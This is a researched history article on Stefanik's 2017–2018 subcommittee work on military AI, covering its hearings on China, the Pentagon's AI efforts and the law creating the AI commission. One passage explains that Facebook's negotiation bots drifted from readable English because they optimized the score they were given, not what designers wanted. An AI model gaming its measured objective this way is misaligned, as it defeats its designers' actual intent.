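# Elise Stefanik's chairmanship of the House Emerging Threats and Capabilities Subcommittee and artificial intelligence, 2017–2018

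## What was the subcommittee, and what could its chair do about AI?

Elise Stefanik, a Republican from New York, chaired the House Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities during the 115th Congress (2017–2018). Jim Langevin, a Democrat from Rhode Island, was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The subcommittee oversaw the Pentagon's research and much of its newer technology. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) matters to the history of American AI policy mainly because of a bill Stefanik introduced in March 2018. The bill led to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission), which Congress created that summer in its annual defense law.

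### The subcommittee's territory

The House Armed Services Committee oversees the Department of Defense. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *House Armed Services Committee*, the committee changes defense policy mainly by drafting the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets that policy and authorizes defense spending. In 2017 and 2018, Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, chaired the full committee, which divided its work among seven subcommittees.

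The rules that the House Armed Services Committee (2017) adopted on January 12, 2017 made Stefanik's subcommittee responsible for special operations forces, counterterrorism, counter-proliferation, science and technology, information technology, homeland defense, cyber operations, information operations and the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which helps other countries secure or destroy weapons of mass destruction. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk, long-term research, fell under science and technology. The rules do not list AI, which the subcommittee handled as part of science and technology. It had to divide its time between AI and subjects as different as special operations and chemical weapons.

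The same rules reserved some matters for the full committee, including the organization and reform of the Department of Defense, acquisition policy, technology transfer and export controls. This seriously restricted what the subcommittee could do about military AI, because those matters included who should run the Pentagon's AI work, how it should buy commercial software and what it should keep from China. In practice the rule was applied loosely. The subcommittee's last hearing of the term, in December 2018, was about how the Pentagon had organized its AI work, and apparently no one objected.

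The subcommittee was small, with ten Republicans and eight Democrats at the start. Liz Cheney of Wyoming was vice chair. Its hearing transcripts from early 2018 list two professional staff members and a clerk.

### The chair's tools

A subcommittee chair's most visible tool was the open hearing. The chair set the date after consulting Thornberry, the other subcommittee chairs and the ranking member. Witnesses had to file written testimony 48 hours ahead, and the committee put it online within a day of their appearance. Members other than the chair and ranking member had five minutes each for questions. Only two members had to be present to take testimony, so a chair could get officials to answer questions about a subject on the record even if few colleagues attended.

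The subcommittee could close a hearing only if a majority of its members were present and voted in open session that disclosure would endanger national security, compromise law enforcement information or break a law or House rule. Briefings and roundtables were less formal, and the subcommittee held many of them. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2018) gives a total of 36 subcommittee meetings and hearings over the two years but lists only 13 published hearings. Briefings, some of them classified, seem to account for most of the difference. Members and companies can speak more freely in such sessions, but outsiders learn little from them. The report gives only the title and date of Stefanik's roundtable with the AI industry on June 21, 2018.

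The subcommittee's part of the NDAA mattered more than any hearing, since it could become law. The bill for fiscal year 2018 is a good example of the route:

- On June 20, 2017 the subcommittee released its "mark", its draft of the provisions in its own area, and it met on the draft the next day.
- On June 28 the full committee amended the whole bill and approved it by 60 votes to 1.
- The House passed the bill on July 14, by 344 to 81, and the Senate passed its own version on September 18, by 89 to 8.
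- Negotiators from both chambers finished a common text on November 8, and the President signed it on December 12.

A subcommittee chair had the most influence at the first of these steps. After that, Thornberry, the full committee, the House, the Senate or the negotiators could each drop or rewrite a provision, and only the full committee could send a bill to the House floor. The effort was worthwhile because the bill was almost certain to pass. By 2017, Congress had enacted one for 56 years in a row.

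The committee also used the written report it attached to each year's bill to direct the Pentagon to brief members or study a question. Officials usually comply with these directions, even though they are not law, because the same committee will write the next year's bill. In 2017 the committee used one to ask how the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, would fit in with the rest of the department.

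Like any other member, a chair could also propose amendments for the House floor. The House Rules Committee normally decides which ones the House will debate.

Finally, a chair could introduce her own bill. Few such bills pass alone, and Stefanik did not present hers as needing to. The House Armed Services Committee's *A Review and Assessment of the Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request* (2019), the transcript of a hearing on March 14, 2018, records her announcing AI legislation for the following week that would "start the discussion" and saying she looked forward to crafting solutions with colleagues and the Pentagon for that year's NDAA. The separate bill served as a draft for the NDAA. A subcommittee chair was well placed to move provisions from one to the other because she helped write the NDAA.

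### What a chair could not do

None of these tools could provide funding by themselves, because Congress funds the military in two steps. An authorization creates or continues a program, sets its terms and recommends or caps a sum. An appropriation is a separate law that lets the department spend the money. The NDAA for fiscal year 2019 authorized $75 million for a new program of "national security innovation activities", but the Pentagon could not spend it until Congress appropriated the money. The forerunners of the Armed Services Committee handled both steps for the military from 1885 until 1920, when the House returned all appropriations to its Appropriations Committee.

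A chair also could not give orders to Pentagon officials, who answer to the Secretary of Defense and the President. A chair's proposals bind them only after becoming law. Stefanik could not start or close an AI project or choose who ran one. She could not issue a subpoena on her own either. A subpoena needed Thornberry's agreement, consultation with the full committee's ranking member and a majority vote with most of the subcommittee present. Thornberry or a member designated by the committee then had to sign it, and only the full House could enforce it. In practice, a chair could question officials publicly and repeatedly, and help shape the one defense bill that Congress always passed.

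### The Pentagon's AI work when the term began

Most of what people called AI in 2017 was machine learning. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, while in machine learning the programmer writes a procedure that works them out from examples. Given thousands of pictures that people have labeled "truck" or "no truck", the procedure repeatedly measures how often the program errs and adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Deep learning does this with many layers of such numbers. By 2017 these systems could match people on a standard test of sorting photographs, transcribe clear speech, produce a usable translation and beat the best human players of the board game Go. Each system did one job and usually needed an enormous number of examples to learn it. A program that had learned to spot vehicles in a desert might fail in snow, small deliberate changes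 to an image could fool it, and it could not reliably explain its results. Programs that wrote text became incoherent within a few sentences.

Drone video suited the technique well because the military collected far more footage than its analysts could watch, and finding a vehicle in a frame is a sorting task. In April 2017 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, to train software to pick out objects in drone video and flag them for analysts. (Stefanik spoke in 2018 of an "Algorithmic Warfare Working Group", almost certainly meaning the same team.) Maven had a narrow, practical aim and relied on commercial companies, including Google, which decided in June 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested.

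The Defense Innovation Unit's job was to get such companies to work with the military at all. The Pentagon had opened it in Silicon Valley in 2015 to find commercial technology and test it for military use. Until 2018 it was called the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx. Congress plainly had doubts about where the unit belonged. The committee raised the question in 2017, and the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 again required a report on how the unit fitted into the department's wider research.

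Stefanik wanted a single strong official to guide these scattered new offices. In late 2016 Congress had decided to break up the Pentagon's acquisition and technology office and re-establish an Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, a title last used in the 1980s. The change took effect in February 2018, so nobody held the job during the first year of Stefanik's term. The House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019), the transcript of a hearing on January 9, 2018, shows what she hoped for from Mike Griffin, then the nominee. She said the Under Secretary should be the "prime mover to drive change and foster innovation within the Department". The Under Secretary would give direction to the military services, the laboratories and the defense industry, and would guide newer groups such as DIUx and the algorithmic warfare team, whose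 work she feared would otherwise amount to "one-off quick gains". She also thought the Under Secretary could lead a national discussion of science and technology policy.

This was a reasonable diagnosis, but the remedy depended on the Pentagon giving that official responsibility for AI. It did so only in part, because it put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which it set up later in 2018, under its Chief Information Officer instead.

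### Before 2018

Before Stefanik led it, the subcommittee held a hearing on a related subject, autonomy, which is a machine's ability to act without an operator directing each step. The hearing took place on November 19, 2015, under Joe Wilson, a South Carolina Republican. Langevin was already ranking member, and Stefanik was listed last among the Republican members. Autonomy and machine learning overlap but are not the same. One of Langevin's examples was the Phalanx, a ship's gun for close defense that can engage incoming missiles by itself and dates from long before deep learning.

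Langevin's opening statement in the House Armed Services Committee's *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (2016) consisted largely of questions that would return in later debates about military AI: how the department should define autonomy, who in the chain of command is responsible when a system depends less on its operator, and whether some lethal capabilities should always keep a human in the loop. The witnesses replied cautiously. Greg Zacharias, the Air Force's chief scientist, said that its approach was to keep airmen at the center of critical decisions. Frank Kelley, who ran unmanned systems for the Navy, told members that "despite the claims of some, autonomy is not a solved problem", and that the armed forces had a moral duty to work out an ethical and legal framework alongside the technology. The hearing was mainly about unmanned vehicles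 and how far people would trust them, but it shows that the subcommittee's interest in autonomous machines predated the contest with China.

For 2017 there is little to report. The subcommittee held five open hearings that year:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| March 15 | Information warfare and counter-propaganda |
| March 23 | Countering weapons of mass destruction |
| April 26 | Managing and buying information technology |
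| May 2 | Thirty years of U.S. Special Operations Command |
| May 23 | The budget of U.S. Cyber Command |

None had AI in its title, and neither did any of the year's briefings. The nearest was a session on May 17 about keeping a technological lead over foreign rivals. AI may well have come up there or elsewhere, since titles don't show everything discussed in closed sessions. But AI was also missing from Stefanik's account, in January 2018, of what the subcommittee had recently studied about China. She named cyber capabilities, information warfare, hypersonic weapons and directed energy, and introduced AI among the newer technologies that the members would now take up. The committee's summary of its science and technology provisions in the NDAA for fiscal year 2018 contains nothing on AI, while the following year's summary opens with the Commission. Almost all of Stefanik's record on AI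 as chair therefore dates from 2018.

### Later names and leaders

Democrats won control of the House in November 2018. Eight days after the election, in *Opening Remarks of Chairwoman Stefanik*, Stefanik thanked Langevin for two years of joint work and looked forward to more of it. The two then swapped roles, with Inside Defense listing Langevin as chair and Stefanik as ranking member for the next Congress. The panel became the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities. The jurisdiction set out in the House Armed Services Committee's *About the Subcommittee* still did not mention AI by name.

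In February 2021 the committee replaced that panel with two new ones, as Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel* (2021) reported. A subcommittee under Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, took over intelligence and special operations. Langevin kept responsibility for technology as chair of the new Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems. Republicans regained the House in 2023, and Ballotpedia's *United States House Committee on Armed Services* lists Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin as the next chair. The panel took its present name, the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation, in the same Congress.

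Don Bacon of Nebraska chairs the subcommittee in 2025 and 2026, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Rogers Welcomes Members to HASC for 119th Congress*. He must have taken over before the previous term ended, because his office's *Bacon Welcomes Members to Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation* describes him as "returning as Chair". The committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026), which members adopted in January 2025, now list artificial intelligence first among the programs the subcommittee oversees, ahead of cyber security.

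## What did the hearings of January and March 2018 find out about AI?

The subcommittee's first hearing of 2018, on January 9, was about Chinese technology in general. Three researchers from Washington think tanks testified: Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security and William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The hearing lasted an hour and forty minutes and covered AI along with quantum computing, gene editing, satellites and foreign investment. It produced useful evidence about China, but also one badly misread number. At the second hearing, on March 14, five officials presented the Pentagon's science budget, and two of them described its AI work. This hearing showed that the Pentagon was still finding out what AI work it was paying for.

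### China's plan for 2030

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, put it into English within two weeks, so members could have read it well before the hearing. It has three steps:

| By | Aim for Chinese AI | Size of the core AI industry | Size of related industries |
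|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Stefanik described this as a plan for "achieving dominance" in AI by 2030 and as part of a top-down, government-driven agenda. Her description is a little stronger than the text, which called for companies to choose the technology and lead on commercial standards while the government planned, regulated and gave support. The plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top specialists.

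### What the witnesses knew about Chinese AI

Scharre gave the most detailed evidence on research. He told members that Chinese researchers had published more papers on deep learning than Americans had since 2014. In 2017, a leading AI conference had accepted roughly as many papers from China as from the United States. Chinese teams had also dominated ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in pictures, for two years. The United States still held more AI patents, though China's total was growing faster. Carter added in his written testimony that researchers cited American papers more often than Chinese ones, which suggests that the American papers were better on average. Scharre ranked China second in the world, whereas Carter called the competition "neck and neck".

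Stefanik and the witnesses thought China would have an advantage in the data that machine learning needs. It had 730 million internet users, who seemed more willing than Westerners to share personal information, and Stefanik expected it to hold about 30 percent of the world's data by 2030. Carter countered that American companies had a head start on the other 70 percent, and that Facebook alone had more users than China had people, spread over many countries. These shares are a poor guide to military AI, since a program can't learn to find vehicles in drone video from records of phone payments.

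The witnesses agreed most about the importance of skilled people. Scharre called human capital the most essential part of American competitiveness and wanted to attract and keep foreign researchers. He cited Qi Lu, a Chinese-born executive who had left Microsoft for the Chinese search company Baidu, and news reports that Chinese firms saw the Trump administration's immigration policies as a chance to recruit. Carter thought the best people in many of these fields still worked at American institutions, and he wanted Chinese students to keep coming and then stay.

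Scharre and Carter also told members that China could move commercial AI into its armed forces more easily than the United States could. Scharre blamed "largely self-imposed" barriers. The Pentagon bought everything through a system designed for aircraft carriers, and software companies disliked its slowness, paperwork, low profits and demands for their intellectual property. China had a policy of "military-civil fusion" that brought companies and military researchers together. This was the hearing's most important claim for the subcommittee's work, but the evidence for it was thin. The witnesses described Chinese policy and organization but didn't name any commercial AI system that the Chinese military had put into service. Carter's written testimony traces China's approach to American models such as the Defense Innovation Unit.

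### Should the Pentagon have an AI center?

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley, was not on the subcommittee, but Stefanik let him take part. He asked the witnesses what they would think of an AI center within the Department of Defense.

Cheng thought a center would be less useful than lighter regulation or prize competitions, which had drawn private money into space technology. He expected it to be "yet another bureaucracy" that would have to buy things under the same rules everyone was complaining about. Scharre supported a center if its main job was to bring in what companies had already made. Carter also supported a center, and pointed out that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, had recommended one.

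Khanna then asked whether such a center should be inside the department or outside it, like the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia. Scharre preferred inside, because the government needed to bring in AI more than invent it. Carter agreed but warned that a center would achieve little unless the Pentagon also reformed its purchasing. Cheng softened his earlier answer. He said he did not oppose a center but doubted it would make commanders use AI, given how the services had resisted drones. The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center later that year.

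The witnesses also disagreed about money. Scharre doubted that AI needed more government funding, since Washington would never match what Google and Facebook were spending. He thought the Pentagon's problem was access to existing technology, and that it had to learn to buy in months instead of years. Carter wanted more public money for basic research that might take 20 or 30 years to produce results, because companies had little reason to fund it. The two positions are largely compatible, since Scharre was talking about getting existing technology into use and Carter about developing the technology that would follow.

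Foreign investment was a harder problem. Several members wanted to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Scharre suggested that the executive branch keep a list of critical technologies. Cheng replied that officials always add to such lists and rarely remove anything. Carter thought AI was particularly difficult to list because its value for security comes from combining technologies that look harmless individually. A list broad enough to include them could seriously damage the commercial industry.

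Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, raised an issue closer to a national AI strategy, which was that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had been without a director for a year. Scharre said that AI work from the end of the Obama administration was continuing through inertia, but that decisions about research across the whole government needed leadership from the White House. Carter feared that the staff doing this work would have nobody to report to. Cheng was less troubled. He preferred a vacancy to a director who promoted technical cooperation with China, as he said an earlier director had done in space.

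### The $150 billion that was not a budget

Khanna began his questions by saying he had read in the testimony that China was proposing almost $150 billion of AI funding over the next five years, while the US government invested about $1 billion in total. None of the witnesses corrected him.

None of the three written statements contains the $150 billion figure. It almost certainly came from the Chinese plan's target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry in 2030. Ma (2017) converted that sum to $147.9 billion in the China Daily article *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard*. *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (Caixin Global, 2017) gives the same trillion yuan as the industry's annual revenue. The plan's 2020 target of 150 billion yuan could also have caused the confusion, but that is only about $22 billion. Khanna was therefore comparing the size China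 hoped its AI industry would reach in twelve years with what the American government was already spending on research.

The $1 billion did come from Carter's written testimony, which said that two Chinese cities alone had pledged $7 billion for AI projects, against $1.1 billion of US government research and development in 2015. Langevin found this confusing and asked whether it compared "apples and apples". Carter conceded that, strictly, it did not. The comparison set local pledges, with no period given, against one year of federal research spending, and left out private money on both sides. His main point was that Chinese governments were investing at every level, while Washington was investing very little. He thought the United States had a huge advantage in private investment, partly because its investors had decades of practice and chose better.

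A fair comparison is between the two governments' research spending, and researchers later attempted one. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated that China's public investment in AI R&D was a few billion dollars in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure, but were surer that it was not tens of billions a year. Khanna's $150 billion over five years would have meant $30 billion a year. The Science and Technology Policy Institute examined more Chinese grants and found even less AI spending in one of the main programs. It used the US government's definition of AI research instead of counting every project described as AI.

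By this measure, the estimate for China was close to planned US spending for fiscal year 2020, according to South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. Most of China's money seemed to go to non-military research, as MIT Technology Review noted, whereas most of the American budget was for defense. The military figures are the most doubtful because of secrecy. South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* reported that a later study from Acharya and Arnold's research center concluded the Chinese military might be spending more on AI than the American one.

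### The Pentagon describes its own AI work

On March 14, Stefanik asked about the Pentagon's strategy, after members had heard a lot about China's in January. Mike Griffin, the new Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, had been in office for three weeks and did not attend. Mary Miller, a senior official in his office, answered, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript.

Miller said the department had begun the previous September to pull together what its different parts were doing in AI. An opening conference surprised the organizers, because everybody seemed to have a use for AI in mind. Weekly meetings followed, with over 40 organizations and typically more than 150 people. The strategy that they were preparing had five goals:

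- Foundations: a trained workforce, partnerships, data, standards and policy.
- Technical superiority in fields such as machine learning, robotics and advanced computing, and in how people and AI work together.
- Better business functions, including finance, medicine, contracts and training.
- Better intelligence analysis, for which Project Maven was the example.
- Lethality, meaning AI in command and control, communications and the survival of forces in combat.

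Miller said that her colleagues were still trying to understand where the money was going, and she gave no total for AI, no completion date and no order of priority among the goals. She did not answer Stefanik's question about how the subcommittee could help, and her written statement mentioned AI only in passing. Stefanik wanted a strong Under Secretary to lead on AI, but Steven Walker, the director of DARPA, told the subcommittee that Griffin had publicly named hypersonic weapons as his top priority.

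In his written statement, in the House Armed Services Committee print, Walker explained what DARPA was adding to commercial AI by dividing the field's history into three waves. In the first, people wrote down expert knowledge as rules for a computer to follow. The second was machine learning, which Walker thought "really should be called machine training", because people train a program on one large set of data. DARPA wanted a third wave of systems that would cope with change and give reasons for their answers.

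Walker named two programs with this aim. Explainable AI was meant to produce systems that told users how they had reached an answer, so that users would know when to trust them. Another program dealt with "lifelong learning", in which a machine adjusts to new conditions and recovers its accuracy. When Stefanik asked about threats from adversaries, he mentioned faked images and videos and a program to detect them. That program appears in the transcript as "Metaphor", almost certainly a mishearing of MediFor, short for Media Forensics. DARPA had chosen real weaknesses to work on, and soldiers have more reason than most users to care about them. But the three waves were less accurate as a forecast, because most of the progress since 2018 has come from training much larger second-wave systems on much more data.

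### Stefanik, Langevin and control of AI

Stefanik opened both hearings by discussing foreign competition. In March she cited a 25 percent rise in Russia's basic research budget and China's aim to lead in AI by 2030. Langevin promised to cosponsor her coming AI bill. He also accused China that day of poaching and stealing American technology.

He differed over the strategy's purpose. In January he said it should foster American technology as a whole and not just "counter one country's activities". He wanted the United States to keep sharing research with other countries, and he asked how it could lead in setting international rules for new technologies. Citing Elon Musk's warning that AI was the biggest threat to humanity's existence, he also asked how to make sure other nations developed AI responsibly. Cheng recommended giving companies and other private groups a say in the rules, because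 China wanted only governments to have one. Scharre and Carter talked about education, immigration and alliances. Nobody addressed the danger Musk had described. Scharre had come closest earlier, when he warned Khanna that people could trick machine learning systems. For instance, a program that scanned airport luggage might have a weakness that let someone smuggle a bomb through.

Langevin returned to the subject in March. He said that Facebook had recently shut down an experiment in which AI programs started talking to each other in a language nobody knew, and he hoped that AI would not "get away from us". The experiment was real, but he was wrong about why it was stopped. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues, describes training programs to bargain over books, hats and balls, first by imitating human negotiators and then by practicing to get better deals.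 When two programs practiced together and both kept changing, their messages drifted away from ordinary English because the scoring rewarded good deals, not readable sentences. The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they kept one of the pair fixed during practice. Press reports that summer said that alarmed engineers had shut the experiment down, and one of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, publicly objected.

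Nothing had escaped anyone's control, but the episode illustrates a modest version of Langevin's concern. The programs optimized for what their designers had measured, which did not include everything the designers wanted.

### Was it a race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the main case against talk of an "AI race" in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that a government that believes it is racing has a reason to skimp on safety and stop talking to its rival. Its rival then does the same, so the belief can produce a dangerous race even where none existed. A year after testifying, Scharre argued similarly in his 2019 article *Killer Apps* that the real danger was the fear of falling behind, rather than falling behind itself, because that fear would push countries into using unsafe systems.

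Carter's written testimony is an example of this pressure. He expected Russia and China to show less restraint over weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. He therefore urged the Pentagon to invest in such weapons, and to field them once they could outperform people and machines working together, including in making ethically acceptable choices. A government that believes its rival is ahead will be tempted to relax that demanding condition. The $150 billion figure also supports the critics. It was implausible, but no one challenged it at a hearing where everyone expected China to be far ahead in spending.

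The Chinese plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and calls for a first-mover advantage, and Cheng told members that China already saw itself in a long struggle with the United States for political supremacy. If he was right, the rivalry would have continued even if Americans had stopped calling it a race, and this is the best reply to critics of the term. Competition also does not have to be reckless. Much of what the witnesses proposed in its name, such as better schooling, more basic research and a welcome for foreign scientists, was harmless and worth doing anyway. The critics have a stronger case about weapons, where being first can mean skipping tests. There was also some room for the cooperation Langevin wanted, since the Chinese plan calls for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

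At the end of 2026 the United States leads modestly in AI models and by a wide margin in computing power. American companies make the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia. At the January 2018 hearing, members asked mostly about investment, data and talent. In his written testimony, Carter called high-end chips a critical enabler of AI and described more than $20 billion of Chinese state support for the industry, but no member asked him about it.

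## How did the call for a national AI strategy become law, and what came of it?

Stefanik asked for a national AI strategy in January 2018. In August Congress passed two more modest measures in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. Section 1051 created a temporary advisory commission, and section 238 directed the Secretary of Defense to plan and organize the Pentagon's AI work. Neither required a strategy for the whole government. The Commission wrote one anyway, in its final report of March 2021, but could only recommend it.

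### From an article to a bill

Stefanik made her request in The Washington Times (2018) on January 28, less than three weeks after the subcommittee's hearing on China. She described what the members had learned as alarming and saw a need to "develop and consider national-level strategies" for AI, genomics and advanced computing. She did not say who should write the strategies, what they should contain or how much the government should spend on them.

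On March 20 she introduced H.R. 5356, the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*. The bill would have set up an 11-member commission to review advances in AI and recommend what the government should do, including how to organize itself better. It did not contain the word "strategy." This retreat was sensible, because the Pentagon had just told the subcommittee that it was still working out where its AI money went, and a strategy written into law that spring would have had very little basis.

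A commission was also cheap, since the bill allowed it at most $10 million from the defense budget. Nextgov pointed out in *How Much Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten National Security?* that the bill set aside nothing for AI research, while the White House was proposing to cut non-defense research spending by more than 19 percent.

Most of the subjects the bill gave the commission concerned competition: investment, basic research, recruitment, shared data and how to keep a technological lead. But the commission also had to consider ethics, privacy and the risks of military AI, including under the law of armed conflict. One listed risk was that a clash between two countries would escalate, which is more likely if machines on both sides react faster than people can intervene. These items were in Stefanik's bill from the start, though they were closer to Langevin's questions at the hearings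 than to hers.

The bill had eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, according to ProPublica (2018). It was unlikely to pass on its own because five committees had jurisdiction over it. It reached Stefanik's subcommittee the day after she introduced it and never came to a vote, but she had intended from the start to put its contents into the NDAA.

On May 9, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a Senate counterpart, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*. They copied much of Stefanik's text but gave the economy equal weight with defense. Their commission would also have studied workers who lost their jobs to AI, the theft of intellectual property and the use of AI by the police. One of its two leaders would have had to be an economist or an expert on the American economy. It would have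 had 15 members, chosen by a wider range of committees.

### What each chamber contributed

Stefanik and Langevin offered the Commission as an amendment to the House's defense bill and adopted the Senate bill's list of 15 members. The House passed its defense bill on May 24. The U.S. Senate's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), which senators passed on June 18, had no AI commission, even though Ernst sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Commission therefore came from the House, while section 238 began as section 226 of the Senate text.

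House and Senate negotiators agreed on a common bill in July. The House approved it 359 to 54 and the Senate 87 to 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 5515)* (2019), and President Trump signed it on August 13.

| | H.R. 5356, March 2018 | Section 1051, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 | 15 |
| Chosen by the executive branch | 3, by the Secretary of Defense | 2 by the Secretary of Defense, 1 by the Secretary of Commerce |
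| Chosen by Congress | 8, by the leaders of the two Armed Services committees | 12, by the leaders of the Armed Services, commerce and intelligence committees |
| Money | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| Deadline for appointments | 90 days after enactment | 90 days after enactment |
| First report | 180 days after enactment | 180 days after enactment |
| Full report | After one year, then annually | After one year, then annually |
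| End date | October 1, 2020 | October 1, 2020 |

Stefanik's bill would have let the Secretary of Defense and the Armed Services leaders choose every member of the Commission, but under the law they chose six of the 15.

The final law narrowed the Commission's subject, however. Stefanik's bill had included "economic risk" among the nation's security needs. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the enacted text directed the Commission to "national security and defense needs", and the text limited the work on ethics and shared data in the same way. The law dropped the Senate bill's items on displaced workers and the police but kept at least one of that bill's additions, a duty to consider how the government should manage AI as it evolves.

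### A plan for the Pentagon

Section 238 was the closest the law came to requiring a strategy, but it covered only the Department of Defense. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to coordinate AI across the services and the department to have a comprehensive strategy, according to its report on the bill, *The John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018). The enacted section left the choice of official to the Secretary of Defense, which allowed the Pentagon to put someone else in charge.

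Whoever got the job had a long list of duties:

- to write a strategic plan for developing AI and getting it into use;
- to direct the work toward the military's most serious gaps, as far as the technology allowed;
- to assess the threat from other countries' AI;
- to make sure that the laboratories and test ranges had the right staff and equipment;
- to draw up rules on what to classify;
- to help develop ethical and legal policies for using AI in operations;
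- to coordinate with industry, other agencies and standards bodies.

The official also had a year to study the future of AI in the department's missions, a task that overlapped with the Commission's review. The RAND Corporation carried out the study and concluded in 2019 that JAIC lacked the authority and control over funding it needed for its task. In section 232 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, Congress had JAIC's director report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense instead of the Chief Information Officer, in line with the Commission's advice.

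Section 238 is still in force. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed putting the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in charge of activities under the section (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

### Five definitions of AI

Congress also had to define AI, and used the same definition in sections 1051 and 238. It has five parts, which also stand in H.R. 5356. In slightly simplified form, AI includes:

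1. a system that can do tasks in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that improves by learning from data;
2. a system, in software or hardware, that solves tasks calling for human-like abilities such as perception, planning or physical action;
3. a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a neural network;
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
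5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a robot or software agent that pursues goals by perceiving, reasoning and acting.

A system needs to fit only one of these. The fourth alone covers nearly all machine learning, even an email spam filter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said the fifth was apparently meant to cover artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The firm probably read too much into it, since textbooks use similar wording for agents of any ability.

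The definition in Stefanik's bill had appeared in an earlier form in the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced by John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington. LegiScan's *US HB4625* lists that bill together with its identical Senate version of December 12, 2017. Their definition also had five parts, but it mentioned the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, and Stefanik's bill left that out. The scheme goes back further, to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which sorted earlier definitions by whether a system thinks or acts, and whether it does so like a human or rationally. The five parts overlap so much because they began as competing descriptions of the field, which the bills turned into a list.

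Federal agencies still use section 238's definition of AI, which the Office of Management and Budget adopted in its April 2025 memorandum on how agencies should use the technology. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI more briefly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI uses this shorter definition, and the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, a 2026 proposal, would amend the 2020 act. Most modern systems meet both definitions, so the difference matters mainly for older, rule-based software.

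### The Commission's work

Under section 1051, anyone who failed to appoint a member within 90 days lost the right to do so, and the seat disappeared. The rule worked well, and Inside Defense identified appointees from congressional records soon after the deadline in November 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, became chair, and Robert Work, who had started Project Maven, became vice chair. Multichannel News reported in *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission* that other members came from Amazon, Google, Oracle and Microsoft. They knew the technology, but their companies stood to gain if the government bought more of it.

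In January 2019, C4ISRNET asked in a headline whether $10 million and 22 months was enough to shape the future of AI. The Commission's first report was due that February, before the Commission had held a full meeting, and came out in July. Congress then extended the 22 months, giving the Commission until March 2021 to finish and until October 2021 to close down.

Meanwhile the Commission sent proposals to Congress and the President in batches, so that lawmakers could use them in the yearly defense bill. A single report in 2021 would have missed two of those bills. One batch, in the summer of 2020, had 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*.

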